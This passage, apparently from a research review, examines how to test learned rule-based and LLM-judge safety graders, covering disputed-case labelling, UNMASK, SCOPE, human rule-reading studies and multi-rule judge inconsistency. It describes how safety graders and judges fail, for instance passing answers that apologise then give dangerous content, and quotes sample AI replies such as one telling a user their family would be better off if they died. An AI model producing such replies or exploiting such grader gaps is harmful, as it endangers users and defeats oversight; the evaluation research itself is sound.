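Two education experts then each labelled 60 disputed remarks and wrote down their reasons, which took an average of 2.8 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol used the 120 answers to revise the codebook. On 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled, the LLMs' accuracy rose from 53.4% with the early codebook to 64.9%. A codebook that the same experts had refined by hand over six months gave 57.8%. When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook from the disagreements without expert input, accuracy did not improve (53.1%).

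The comparison with six months of work makes the method look better than it is, because the experts had already spent those months on the project and their reasons could include what they had learned. Every version of the method also used disputed remarks, so the study can't show how much worse the method would have done with randomly chosen remarks.

The written reasons may have helped as much as the choice of cases. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) added spurious features to training data and found that models trained on both reasons and labels did best on clean test data for every dataset and sample size. For example, a clinician who explains that a reply is dangerous because it ignores the patient's history names the predicate the learner needs.

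Disputed cases can help only if the unlabelled data contains some. If every unlabelled reply from the chatbot is either short and dangerous or long and safe, all five conditions agree on every reply, and there is no disputed case to ask about. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods that train models to disagree on unlabelled data similarly depend on what that data contains. On a simple artificial task, one method found the true pattern only when the unlabelled cases reversed the spurious link, while another found it when the spurious feature and the label were unrelated in those cases.

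The candidates can also share a mistake. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested whether language models write programs that behave differently when a task is missing details. On 50.3% to 73.0% of such tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark, all ten sampled programs behaved identically, so comparing them did not reveal that anything was missing. A tester who uses several LLMs to find disputed safety cases can expect to miss some gaps in the same way.

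### Editing one feature at a time

When the needed case doesn't exist, the tester can create it. For example, reply 1 is short and gives a dose without checking the patient's history. The tester can add 50 words of harmless text to it and ask the clinician to label the result. If the clinician still labels it unsafe, the tester has the long, unsafe reply needed to eliminate `short_reply`.

The same procedure works for any literal in a rule. The tester takes a reply that the rule flags correctly, changes it so that one literal no longer holds, and asks for a new label. If the literal matters, the changed reply should be safe, unless it contains some other danger. To test the intended rule, the tester removes the dose from one copy of the reply and adds a question about the patient's history to another. Testing three literals on five replies each takes 15 labels.

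Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated a similar check for neural text classifiers, where the tester doesn't know in advance which features the model uses. It has several stages:

1. An LLM reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
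3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. Code checks that the pattern has gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.
5. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than a set minimum, UNMASK counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.

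The main test used MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including words shared by the two sentences and negative words such as "never". The edits confirmed that BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a stronger model from 2019, used six. Neither model used one pattern that was strongly associated with its label, with an odds ratio of 10, so a correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a classifier depends on it.

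On film reviews and similar texts, UNMASK found words that tended to appear with positive or negative labels, but the edits confirmed none of the patterns it could test, five on one dataset and eight on another. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words that express sentiment are part of what the task measures. They audited 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

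They also ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between AI answers. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and always occurred with the same verdict. In another section, length and formatting were associated with rejected answers. They had no model to test here, so these results are only correlations. The refusal result is also hard to interpret. If the request was dangerous, the refusal may be what made the answer safe, but a grader that looked only for an apology would pass an answer that apologised and then gave the dangerous information.

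A learned rule doesn't need the difficult part of UNMASK, because we can see that `short_reply` depends on length without running an experiment. We still need to know whether length has anything to do with danger. UNMASK doesn't test this, because its edits are supposed to leave the label unchanged. A safety tester has to let the expert decide whether an edit changes the label. The full method could still help with predicates that an LLM answers. If adding a polite disclaimer changes the LLM's answer to `checks_history`, the answer depends on something besides history.

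Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that edits have limits. Removing one pattern can change other properties of the text, and when several patterns occur together, UNMASK usually removes them all, so the measured effect is an upper bound for each. Patterns written as code also leave out shortcuts that depend on topic or style. Editing the literals of a safety rule has a further limit because it tests only the conditions already in the rule. It can expose `short_reply`, but it can't show that the rule should also cover ignored stomach ulcers.

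### Testing on another source

Testing on data from another source doesn't require guessing which feature is spurious. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists this test among the "stress tests" that researchers recommend in addition to measuring ordinary accuracy, along with checks on subgroups and on specific edits to the input.

In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT was right more than 80% of the time on test sentences from the same source as its training data. On HANS, a test set built so that shared words are a poor guide to the right answer, its accuracy was about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. RoBERTa reached 74% on HANS. Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts also did worse on datasets left out of training, though the drop was much smaller.

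For the medication rule, the tester could collect replies from a second chatbot that writes longer ones. If half its dangerous replies are long, `short_reply` misses each dangerous reply with probability 1/2, so five dangerous replies expose the rule 97% of the time. Labeling these takes much less work than labeling the hundreds that the sample-size bound requires, because a rule that fails this often is easy to catch.

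The tester should report results for each source separately. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) shows why with its artificial training data. It splits each set of 24 to 48 examples into two halves and adds three spurious features whose link to the label reverses from one half to the other. Over the whole set, each of these features is unrelated to the label, so a simple correlation can't distinguish them from other features. Someone has to compare the halves to see that these features fail in one of them. Similarly, in real data, a feature that works in a large source and fails in a small one could still do fairly well on average.

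Testing on a second source exposes a spurious rule only if the spurious link is absent there, and the tester may not know whether it is. For example, two chatbots could both write short replies when they skip the patient's history, particularly if one learned from the other's output. Accuracy may also fall because the new cases are harder or because the experts who labelled them are stricter, a possibility suggested by the disagreements among psychiatrists. The tester therefore has to examine the errors to find out why accuracy fell.

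### Generating cases from the written policy

If the organisation has a written policy, that policy can serve as something closer to the specification that CEGIS assumes. A tester can compare it with the learned rule and write cases on which the two differ. For example, if the policy forbids recommending a dose without checking the patient's history and the rule only counts words, an obvious case is a long reply that recommends a dose without that check.

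SCOPE, which Mazza and Levi published in October 2026, automates this comparison without using ILP. It turns a policy into a program with three kinds of parts: predicates, which are narrow questions for a small LLM; extractors, which are fixed functions that do things like count words; and Python code that combines the answers into a verdict. Python allows conditions that are awkward to write as simple rules, such as asking one question only if another gets a particular answer.

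The search starts with the whole policy as a single question and a set of human-labelled cases. Each round has these steps:

1. The small LLM answers the program's questions on every case.
2. A strong LLM traces each error to a badly worded question or to the code, and proposes changes. Every change must have a basis in the policy, so a phrase that happens to occur in one case is not enough.
3. Another strong LLM revises the program.
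4. Two "adversaries", also strong LLMs, write cases on which the program and the policy might differ. One examines the whole program and adds up to three cases. The other examines each question separately and adds up to one case for each.
5. A "teacher" LLM labels the new cases from the full policy, without seeing the adversary's intended label. A case enters the training set only if the two labels agree.

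The search ends after eight rounds, or earlier if the program is right on 98% of the training cases. The rule about policy-based changes is a sensible guard against accidental exceptions like `not has_link`. The adversaries address conditions too rare to appear in the original labels.

In one published example, a program checked an automated critic of fitness messages. The critic correctly rejected a message for containing two sentences, but the evidence it cited, three statements joined by semicolons, was false. Under the policy, a correct verdict with false evidence is a "bug". The program accepted the critic's work because it confirmed that the message broke the sentence rule but did not check the evidence.

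Another example shows how much the result depends on the teacher's judgment. The policy requires a human agent once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, not counting messages with new information that changes the situation. A customer asked for a refund on a missing blender, asked again while reporting that the tracking page now showed "delivered", and then asked a third time. The program counted all three requests, but the teacher decided that the delivery report changed the situation, so the customer had not made the same request three times. Many people would probably agree with the program's count, since the customer wanted the same refund throughout.

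Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks:

- Coaching is the check on the fitness critic.
- Escalation asks whether an agent handed the customer to a person exactly when the policy required it.
- Plan asks whether a research agent's plan follows three rules, such as using only the available tools.
- Tile-match asks which items on a financial dashboard the user means. Its score is the average overlap between the predicted and correct sets of items.

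The table shows accuracy when GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the three small models, answers the questions. For comparison, it includes the same model given the whole policy, the best result from two methods that optimise the prompt, and AFlow, which searches for a sequence of LLM calls.

| Task | Training / test cases | Whole policy | Optimised prompt | AFlow | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 103 / 71 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
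| Escalation | 85 / 286 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Plan | 82 / 81 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Tile-match | 39 / 124 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Across the three small models, SCOPE was best or tied for best in 10 of 12 comparisons. Its advantage shrank as the models got stronger. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, SCOPE scored 0.93, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.89, but an optimised prompt matched it on Coaching and Tile-match. GPT-5.5, given the whole policy and allowed to reason at length, scored 0.94, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.82.

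SCOPE's verdicts were also more stable. Mazza and Levi ran several models five times on Tile-match. Given the whole policy, GPT-5.5 changed its answer between runs on 37% of the cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 26%. When two open-weight models ran a SCOPE program instead, their answers varied on only 5% to 7% of the cases. Stability is valuable in a grader, but it is not evidence against a spurious rule, because a spurious rule such as `short_reply` also gives a case the same verdict every time.

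The most relevant test removed the adversaries, so the program learned only from the original human-labelled cases. Each figure is an average over five searches with GPT-5.4 nano.

| Task | Without adversaries | With adversaries | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.783 | 0.839 | 0.033 |
| Escalation | 0.816 | 0.815 | not significant |
| Plan | 0.813 | 0.865 | 0.005 |
| Tile-match | 0.744 | 0.782 | 0.045 |

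The generated cases helped on three of the four tasks, but the gains are modest, about four test cases each on Coaching and Plan. The p-values come from one-sided tests and reflect variation between searches. After a standard correction for testing four tasks, only the gain on Plan would remain significant.

This test may understate how much the adversaries contribute. Mazza and Levi split one collection of human-labelled cases into training and test sets, so a condition that is rare in one set is probably rare in the other. Learning such a condition from generated cases would then do little to raise a program's test score.

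The final choice of program has a similar weakness. SCOPE returns the version that scores highest on the original human-labelled cases, because the growing training set makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. It uses the generated cases to guide the search but not to choose the final version. If an early version with a spurious condition did slightly better on the original cases than a later version without it, SCOPE would return the early one. A tester could avoid this by setting aside some generated cases and scoring every version on them as well.

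The larger concern is that a strong model replaces the expert. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the new cases, labelled them and revised the program. The adversary and the teacher read the policy separately, but because they are the same model, they are likely to misread a clause in the same way, and a case based on that misreading would pass the check. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the program's correctness depends on the teacher's reading. They also work for a vendor, Plurai, and built or extended all four datasets. Specialists could label a random sample of the generated cases to estimate how often the teacher is wrong, which would take them far less time than labelling every case.

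Generating cases this way also requires a policy to compare with the rule. A company can write down when to hand a customer to a person, but clinicians may recognise a dangerous reply without being able to state a complete rule for it. Learning from labels is most attractive when experts can't state such a rule, but the tester then has to rely on disputed cases, edits and other sources, all of which need new verdicts from the experts.

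## Can people find a rule's mistakes by reading it?

Reading a rule takes much less effort than collecting new verdicts, and in one well-known case it was enough to reveal a mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One learned rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could explain the rule. Patients with asthma received more intensive care, which lowered their risk.

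The rule described the hospital records correctly, so a test on held-out patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, those patients would not have received the treatment that made it true.

Readability helped because the rule named one familiar condition and the direction of its effect, which doctors could compare with medical knowledge. But the doctors also needed knowledge that the rule did not contain. They would not have found the rule surprising without knowing that asthma is dangerous, and they might have mistaken it for a medical discovery without knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients.

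A spurious rule that matches readers' expectations, like the earlier one about consulting a doctor, doesn't surprise them in the same way. We also can't tell from the asthma case how often reading catches mistakes, because nobody counted the wrong rules that doctors read and accepted.

### What practitioners thought of AutoSpec's rules

Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with an LLM classifier. All ten had developed or deployed machine learning systems for more than a year. They reviewed four scenarios, two involving code and two involving household robots. For each scenario, they saw the agent's trace, the correct label and each method's explanation of its verdict, then rated both methods from 1 to 5.

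| What they rated | AutoSpec | LLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (ease of understanding a verdict) | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability (ease of modifying the method) | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust (confidence in using it in production) | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Each average comes from 40 ratings, so a 4.97 means 39 ratings of 5 and one of 4. Across the three questions, participants preferred AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two methods equally in the other 19.

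This is good evidence that practitioners like symbolic rules. But an auditor has to judge a rule without knowing the right answer, and these participants saw the correct label each time. If a rule had flagged a dangerous trace for the wrong reason, the label "unsafe" would have seemed to confirm the rule. Ma and colleagues didn't ask participants to detect a bad rule. Participants suggested precise edits to the rules, but the paper does not report whether those edits improved any verdicts.

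### How well people apply a correct rule

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) measures a rule's comprehensibility by how accurately, on average, people apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. The title is the computer scientist Donald Michie's term for systems that can teach what they have learned to people, who then do better than they would by studying the examples alone.

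In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course read definitions of four family relations. Each relation had the uninformative name `p`. The students answered seven questions about each definition and suggested a meaningful name for it.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Students who named it wrongly | Average score with correct name | Average score with wrong name |
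|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 46 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 23 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 18 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 39 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

More than half the students gave the grandfather rule a wrong name, but they still answered about five of the seven questions correctly. People can therefore apply a rule to individual cases without understanding its overall meaning. Many wrong names for the grandparent rule were too narrow, such as "grandfather". An auditor who made the same mistake with a safety rule would underestimate how many outputs it flags.

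In the second experiment, 43 students worked on an invented chemistry problem with the same logical structure as "grandparent". Of the 22 who first tried to work out the rule from labelled examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7. They then saw the rules that Metagol, an ILP system, had learned from the examples, and their average rose to 5.24. Some of this gain could have come from practice, but the other group of 21 students, who saw the rules without attempting the problem first, averaged 4.33.

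So a learned rule can give people knowledge that they couldn't easily extract from the examples. But even with the correct rules available, students who knew some Prolog got between 25% and 38% of the questions wrong. Testers shouldn't rely on people to trace verdicts by hand when a program can print the rule that fired and the facts behind it.

### Explanations that don't help

A correct rule can also make its readers perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured this by subtraction:

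effect of an explanation = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

The task was the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into short texts and pictures. The rule for a two-move win, for example, is to make a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none.

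The main comparison used 58 online participants whose first scores were close to average. Half saw explanations and half learned from examples alone. The explanations made no clear difference to performance on one-move wins, improved it on two-move wins (p = 0.028), and reduced it on three-move wins (p = 0.005). After a standard correction for three comparisons, only the reduction on three-move wins would remain significant.

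Ai and his co-authors explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if people can take in the whole rule and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule was simple, but applying it was no easier than looking for the winning move. The three-move rule had seven clauses when written out in full. Participants' written answers suggested that the online group could handle about two clauses, and a small group of students about four.

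The team expresses the first limit as a number of possible programs:

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses people can understand, m is the number of permitted clause templates, p is the number of predicates, and j is the maximum number of literals in a condition. For the students, B = 4⁴ · 2¹², or about a million. But the researchers estimated n from answers in the same experiment, so it doesn't test the limit independently. A safety rule set with ten rules and several exceptions could well exceed the limit, but someone would have to measure this with the people who will read the rules.

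LENS, a later system, used language models to write the explanations. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) first used an ILP system to learn a strategy for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible fault locations most evenly. Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, described the learned program, and either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned their descriptions into plain language.

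LLM judges preferred LENS's explanations to the handmade ones from earlier studies, including the Island Game study. The researchers then recruited 150 people and analysed results from 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also saw LENS's explanations, and 42 saw short explanations by an expert. Everyone then chose tests for 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any type of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

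Among the 56 participants who had done well on their first problem, the expert's text improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation compared with learning from examples alone, while LENS's text made no significant difference. The team examined several subgroups after the main tests had found nothing, so this exploratory result needs a new experiment to confirm it.

The judges' scores therefore did not predict how much people would learn. The experts who chose the final texts also found that some highly rated explanations of one task contained a critical error because they ignored the circuit's structure. AutoSpec's study also relied on ratings, which is a reason for caution, although its raters were people.

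### Why a wrong rule can look convincing

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three properties that people often call interpretability. A rule is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, justifiable if it fits what they already know, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. The asthma rule was comprehensible but not justifiable. The rule about consulting a doctor could have all three properties and still be spurious.

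The researchers showed online workers pairs of learned rules and asked which was more plausible. The 158 pairs concerned poisonous mushrooms, quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and film ratings. Each pair contained a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. The researchers measured the link between length and preference with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. Participants tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (τ = 0.37) and cities (τ = 0.20), and showed no clear preference for shorter or longer rules on the other two subjects.

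People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues", for example, includes people who are only one or the other. When the researchers screened out participants who misunderstood "and" in rules, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but remained for mushrooms (τ = 0.28). A clinician who made this mistake with `gives_dose, not checks_history` would think the rule flags every reply that gives a dose or doesn't check history.

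Another experiment also showed participants how often each rule about films had been right. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the second for 29 of 55 (53%). With only 55 films, the second rule's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 40% to 66%. Across the pairs, participants favoured rules with higher percentages (τ = 0.24), but the number of cases had no significant effect (τ = −0.08). This matters for rules like AutoSpec's one about stolen credentials, which came from a single unsafe trace, because a perfect score on one case could look more convincing than 95% on a hundred.

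These participants were not experts, and they were told they did not need to check whether the rules were correct. The study therefore measured what convinces people, not how well they find errors. But doctors may have similar preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected learned rules as too short.

Preferring longer rules would help with the eight medication replies, where `short_reply` is shorter than the rule a clinician could defend. It would do harm where refinement had added a condition that looked careful but had no basis, like the unsupported upper bounds in the driving rules.

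### Whether transparency helps people notice mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested error detection more directly, though with linear models instead of rules. In four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. In the first three experiments, the model also used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same prediction for each test apartment, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

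People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features.

The test of error detection used apartments with odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced these apartments much too high. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

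In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of transparency disappeared. In the fourth, it disappeared only for participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think transparency was a disadvantage because the numbers in the model distracted people from the apartment itself. Clinicians could likewise judge an answer before they see which rule fired, so that the rule doesn't distract them from a danger it omits.

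Yet the researchers had found the model's weakness by reading it. They saw that it put a high value on each bathroom and designed the odd apartments to exploit this. They were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to price apartments. A specialist who audits a rule before release is more like the researchers, while a clinician who reviews hundreds of flagged answers with the rule on screen is more like a participant. The participants were laypeople using a numerical model, so the size of the effect may not be the same for clinicians using rules.

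### Tracing, editing and finding errors

The best-supported claim is that people can trace a rule's verdicts, at least when the rule is short and correct. They can apply such rules to new cases and predict a simple model's output, though they make a fair number of mistakes.

The claim that people can edit rules has some support. Certain edits are logically guaranteed to only expand or only shrink the set of flagged outputs, and AutoSpec's raters found rules much easier to modify than an LLM classifier. But none of these studies measured whether people's edits made a rule more accurate on new cases.

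The claim that people can find errors has the least support. The asthma rule and the price of a bathroom show that informed readers sometimes find them. But researchers have also published readable rules without mentioning their faults, such as AutoSpec's credentials rule, the poker rule for one pair and the driving rule that treats a smaller gap as safer. Someone who checks these rules carefully can see all three faults, so the question is how often readers would notice them without a hint.

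### An audit with planted errors

An experiment could measure this by mixing sound rules with rules that contain known faults. The researchers would produce each faulty rule by running an ILP learner on deliberately flawed samples, so that its faults resemble those learners make in practice. The medication example suggests four kinds of fault.

| Planted fault | Condition for "unsafe" | Flaw in the sample |
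|---|---|---|
| Odd spurious feature | `uses_list` | All the dangerous replies contain lists |
| Sensible-looking spurious feature | `not says_consult_doctor` | All the dangerous replies lack this advice |
| Accidental exception | `gives_dose, not checks_history, not has_link` | The only harmless reply that would otherwise be flagged contains a link |
| Missing danger | `gives_dose, not checks_history` | No reply asks about a stomach ulcer and then ignores the answer |

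The sound rules should be about as long as the faulty ones and fit their samples equally well, so that people can't identify the faulty rules by length or accuracy. The researchers would also need test replies that contain each planted feature without the real danger, and the danger without the feature, to confirm that every planted fault causes wrong verdicts.

As in the apartment study, every clinician would see the same replies and verdicts. One group would see nothing else, a second would also see the rule, and a third would write down their own reasons for each verdict before seeing the rule. Nobody would see the correct labels or know how many rules were faulty. The clinicians would decide whether to approve the grader, and those who had seen the rule would identify any bad condition and propose a correction. Running the corrected rules on the test replies would show whether the edits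 work.

The number of faults that a clinician catches isn't enough to measure skill, because someone who rejects every rule catches them all. If h is the share of faulty rules that a clinician rejects and f is the share of sound rules that the clinician rejects, a standard measure of the ability to distinguish them is:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, and d′ is 0 for someone who cannot tell faulty rules from sound ones. A clinician who rejects 80% of faulty rules and 60% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.59. One who rejects 60% of faulty rules and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.53, despite catching fewer faulty rules.

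Suppose each group has 30 clinicians who each read ten faulty and ten sound rules, giving 300 judgements of faulty rules per group. If the judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error for a detection rate near 50% would be about 6 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2 between judgements by the same clinician, it would be about 9 points. Using a large pool of rules would prevent a few unusually obvious faults from dominating the result.

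The detection rates would also show how much protection an audit provides. If 20% of learned rules are faulty, and clinicians reject 60% of the faulty rules and 10% of the sound ones, then 10% of the approved rules are still faulty. Separate detection rates for each kind of fault would be even more useful. If clinicians reject `uses_list` but approve `not says_consult_doctor`, testers would know that clinicians can catch absurd rules by reading them, but that sensible-looking rules need to be checked with edited replies or a second source.

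## How do learned rules compare with LLM judges and other graders?

The argument that logical rules are safer than neural networks is older than LLM judges. At a 2021 workshop on AI safety, researchers compared ILP with deep learning and found that ILP made it easier to specify a model's behaviour, control what it could learn, verify the result and edit it. These advantages held only in the narrow domains where ILP worked well.

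A rule set can be formally verified, which nobody can do for an LLM judge. For example, a hospital might require its grader to flag every reply that gives a dose of an opioid. To check a rule set against this requirement, a program searches for a combination of predicates in which a reply gives an opioid dose but no rule flags it. If there is none, the requirement holds for every possible combination. The intended rule from the medication example, `gives_dose, not checks_history`, fails the check because a reply can give an opioid dose after asking about the patient's history. The program needs no labelled replies to find this gap. In 2021, comparable methods for neural networks could handle about 100,000 units at most, far fewer than an LLM has.

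The 2021 comparison also found serious limits to ILP. Renaming a predicate or repeating an example leaves the learned rule unchanged, but reversing one label can produce a completely different rule. ILP also needs data that is already symbolic. Many human concepts seem to depend on degree and on resemblance to familiar cases, which if-then rules capture poorly. Hybrids of ILP and neural networks looked likely to lose most of what made ILP attractive.

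LLMs have since eased one of these limits, because they can turn prose into predicates. But a grader that relies on an LLM for this is a hybrid, so the worry about hybrids applies to it. The tester can also write the rules in plain language and have an LLM apply them, which was hardly an option in 2021.

### A judge with 57 rules

An LLM judge can start grading without any labels. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that such judges can approach human levels of agreement on open-ended text. It also lists known faults, including sensitivity to prompt wording and a preference for long answers and for the judge's own writing.

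LLM judges have another fault when they must apply many rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models: Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The rules were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each model judged 500 conversations in two ways. In one, it saw all 57 rules and gave a verdict on each, then an overall verdict. In the other, it saw one rule per call.

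The researchers scored "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the whole set, so a consistent judge should satisfy

Y(all rules) = max Y(rule i alone), taken over all the rules i.

The judges failed this test on roughly 10% to 30% of the conversations when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the judge was almost always more lenient with the full set.

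A parent asked an AI whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that this response broke the rule, but it found no violation when it saw all 57 rules. In another example from Liao and colleagues, an AI told a user that their family would be better off if they died. Olmo-3-32B counted this as encouraging self-harm only when it saw that rule alone.

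Those two lenient verdicts look plainly wrong, but the study has no answer key, so its percentages show how often verdicts were inconsistent, not how often violations were missed. Some of the strict verdicts may be wrong instead. For example, an AI told a slightly drunk user to take over driving from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B called this a violation under the single rule and acceptable under the full set, and people could reasonably disagree about which verdict is right.

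The test also becomes harder to pass as rules are added, even for a judge whose overall verdict is always correct. Suppose the judge sees a harmless reply and one rule per call, and wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, 57 calls produce at least one false alarm 68% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Many of the largest shifts concerned style, such as whether a reply was concise. But all six judges were also more lenient about a rule that forbids a model from pursuing goals nobody gave it, which is the kind of rule safety testers would least want judges to relax.

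When the judges listed a verdict for each rule, their overall verdict almost always followed from the list, so using a program to combine the verdicts would not have solved this problem. The individual verdicts themselves changed. A rule-based grader avoids the problem only if it asks the LLM about each predicate in a separate call, where the other rules can't affect the answer. A tester who puts 20 questions in one prompt to save money may get the same leniency again.

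Liao and colleagues tried three ways to make LLM judges more consistent. Making the judge list every verdict first reduced inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Training Gemma-4-31B to agree with its own single-rule verdicts lowered its inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The third method left the judge unchanged and had an LLM rewrite the rules. The two best rewrites changed about a fifth of the conversations from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Both rewrites added explicit priorities and exemptions, which a logical rule set has to state anyway.

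### Exceptions to exceptions

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) studied rules whose exceptions have their own exceptions. The researchers work on a commercial rule engine made by Aethis, so they have an interest in the result. They wrote 225 test cases about UK immigration, construction insurance and an invented law on spacecraft crews, and tested eight LLMs on various parts of the set.

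The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. This takes three rules:

`qualifies(P) :- hours_500(P), licence(P).`

`qualifies(P) :- aged_60(P), not orbital(P).`

`qualifies(P) :- hours_1000(P).`

A program checks each rule separately, so an applicant who fails the first can still qualify under the third. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 often missed these alternative ways to qualify. It rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently treating the exemption for veterans as if it depended on age. It got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and all seven errors were wrongful rejections. When the researchers ran those seven cases ten times each, the model got all 70 attempts wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt that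 warned about exceptions reduced the wrongful rejections to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

By April, with the same prompt and no announced change of version, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right. Opus 4.7 got all of them. On the insurance cases, GPT-5.4 went from 56 out of 58 in March to a perfect score on an enlarged set of 74. The team then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, on which four model configurations scored between 18 and 20. Strong models therefore no longer have much trouble with exception chains of this depth, and models released since then probably do even better.

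The more lasting problem is that the verdicts changed under the same model name. A stored rule set can't change this way, but an LLM's answers to the rules' predicates can.

Simpson and colleagues' engine scored 100% on the 225 cases, but its own rules served as the answer key and it received the facts about each applicant as structured data, so the score is not evidence of accuracy. Their test on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from ordinary text, and the engine applied rules that an LLM had written from the task descriptions. Together they got 900 of 949 cases right (94.8%), compared with 871 (91.8%) for Sonnet 4.6 alone and 879 (92.6%) for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 got only 595, mostly because it handled the benchmark's standard prompt badly.

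The engine makes no logical mistakes, so its 49 errors must come from wrongly extracted facts, badly written rules or faults in the answer key. Using the model to read the text and the engine to apply the rules scored three percentage points higher than using the same model alone. The gain was much larger on one task about loan agreements, where the combination got all 27 cases right and Sonnet 4.6 got 16. On most of the other tasks, the gain was small or absent.

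### Between a logical rule and a free verdict

Several systems keep readable rules but change how they find the rules or how they reach a verdict.

In *RLIE*, an LLM reads labelled examples and writes up to ten rules in plain language. The LLM then applies each rule to each text separately, answering +1 if the rule points to the positive class, −1 if it points to the negative class and 0 if it does not apply. Logistic regression turns these answers z into a probability:

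p = σ(b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ)

Here b and the weights β come from the labels, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The system then requests new rules based on the cases it got most wrong. It normally used 200 labels for training and 200 for validation, on tasks such as recognising fake hotel reviews and signs of stress in online posts.

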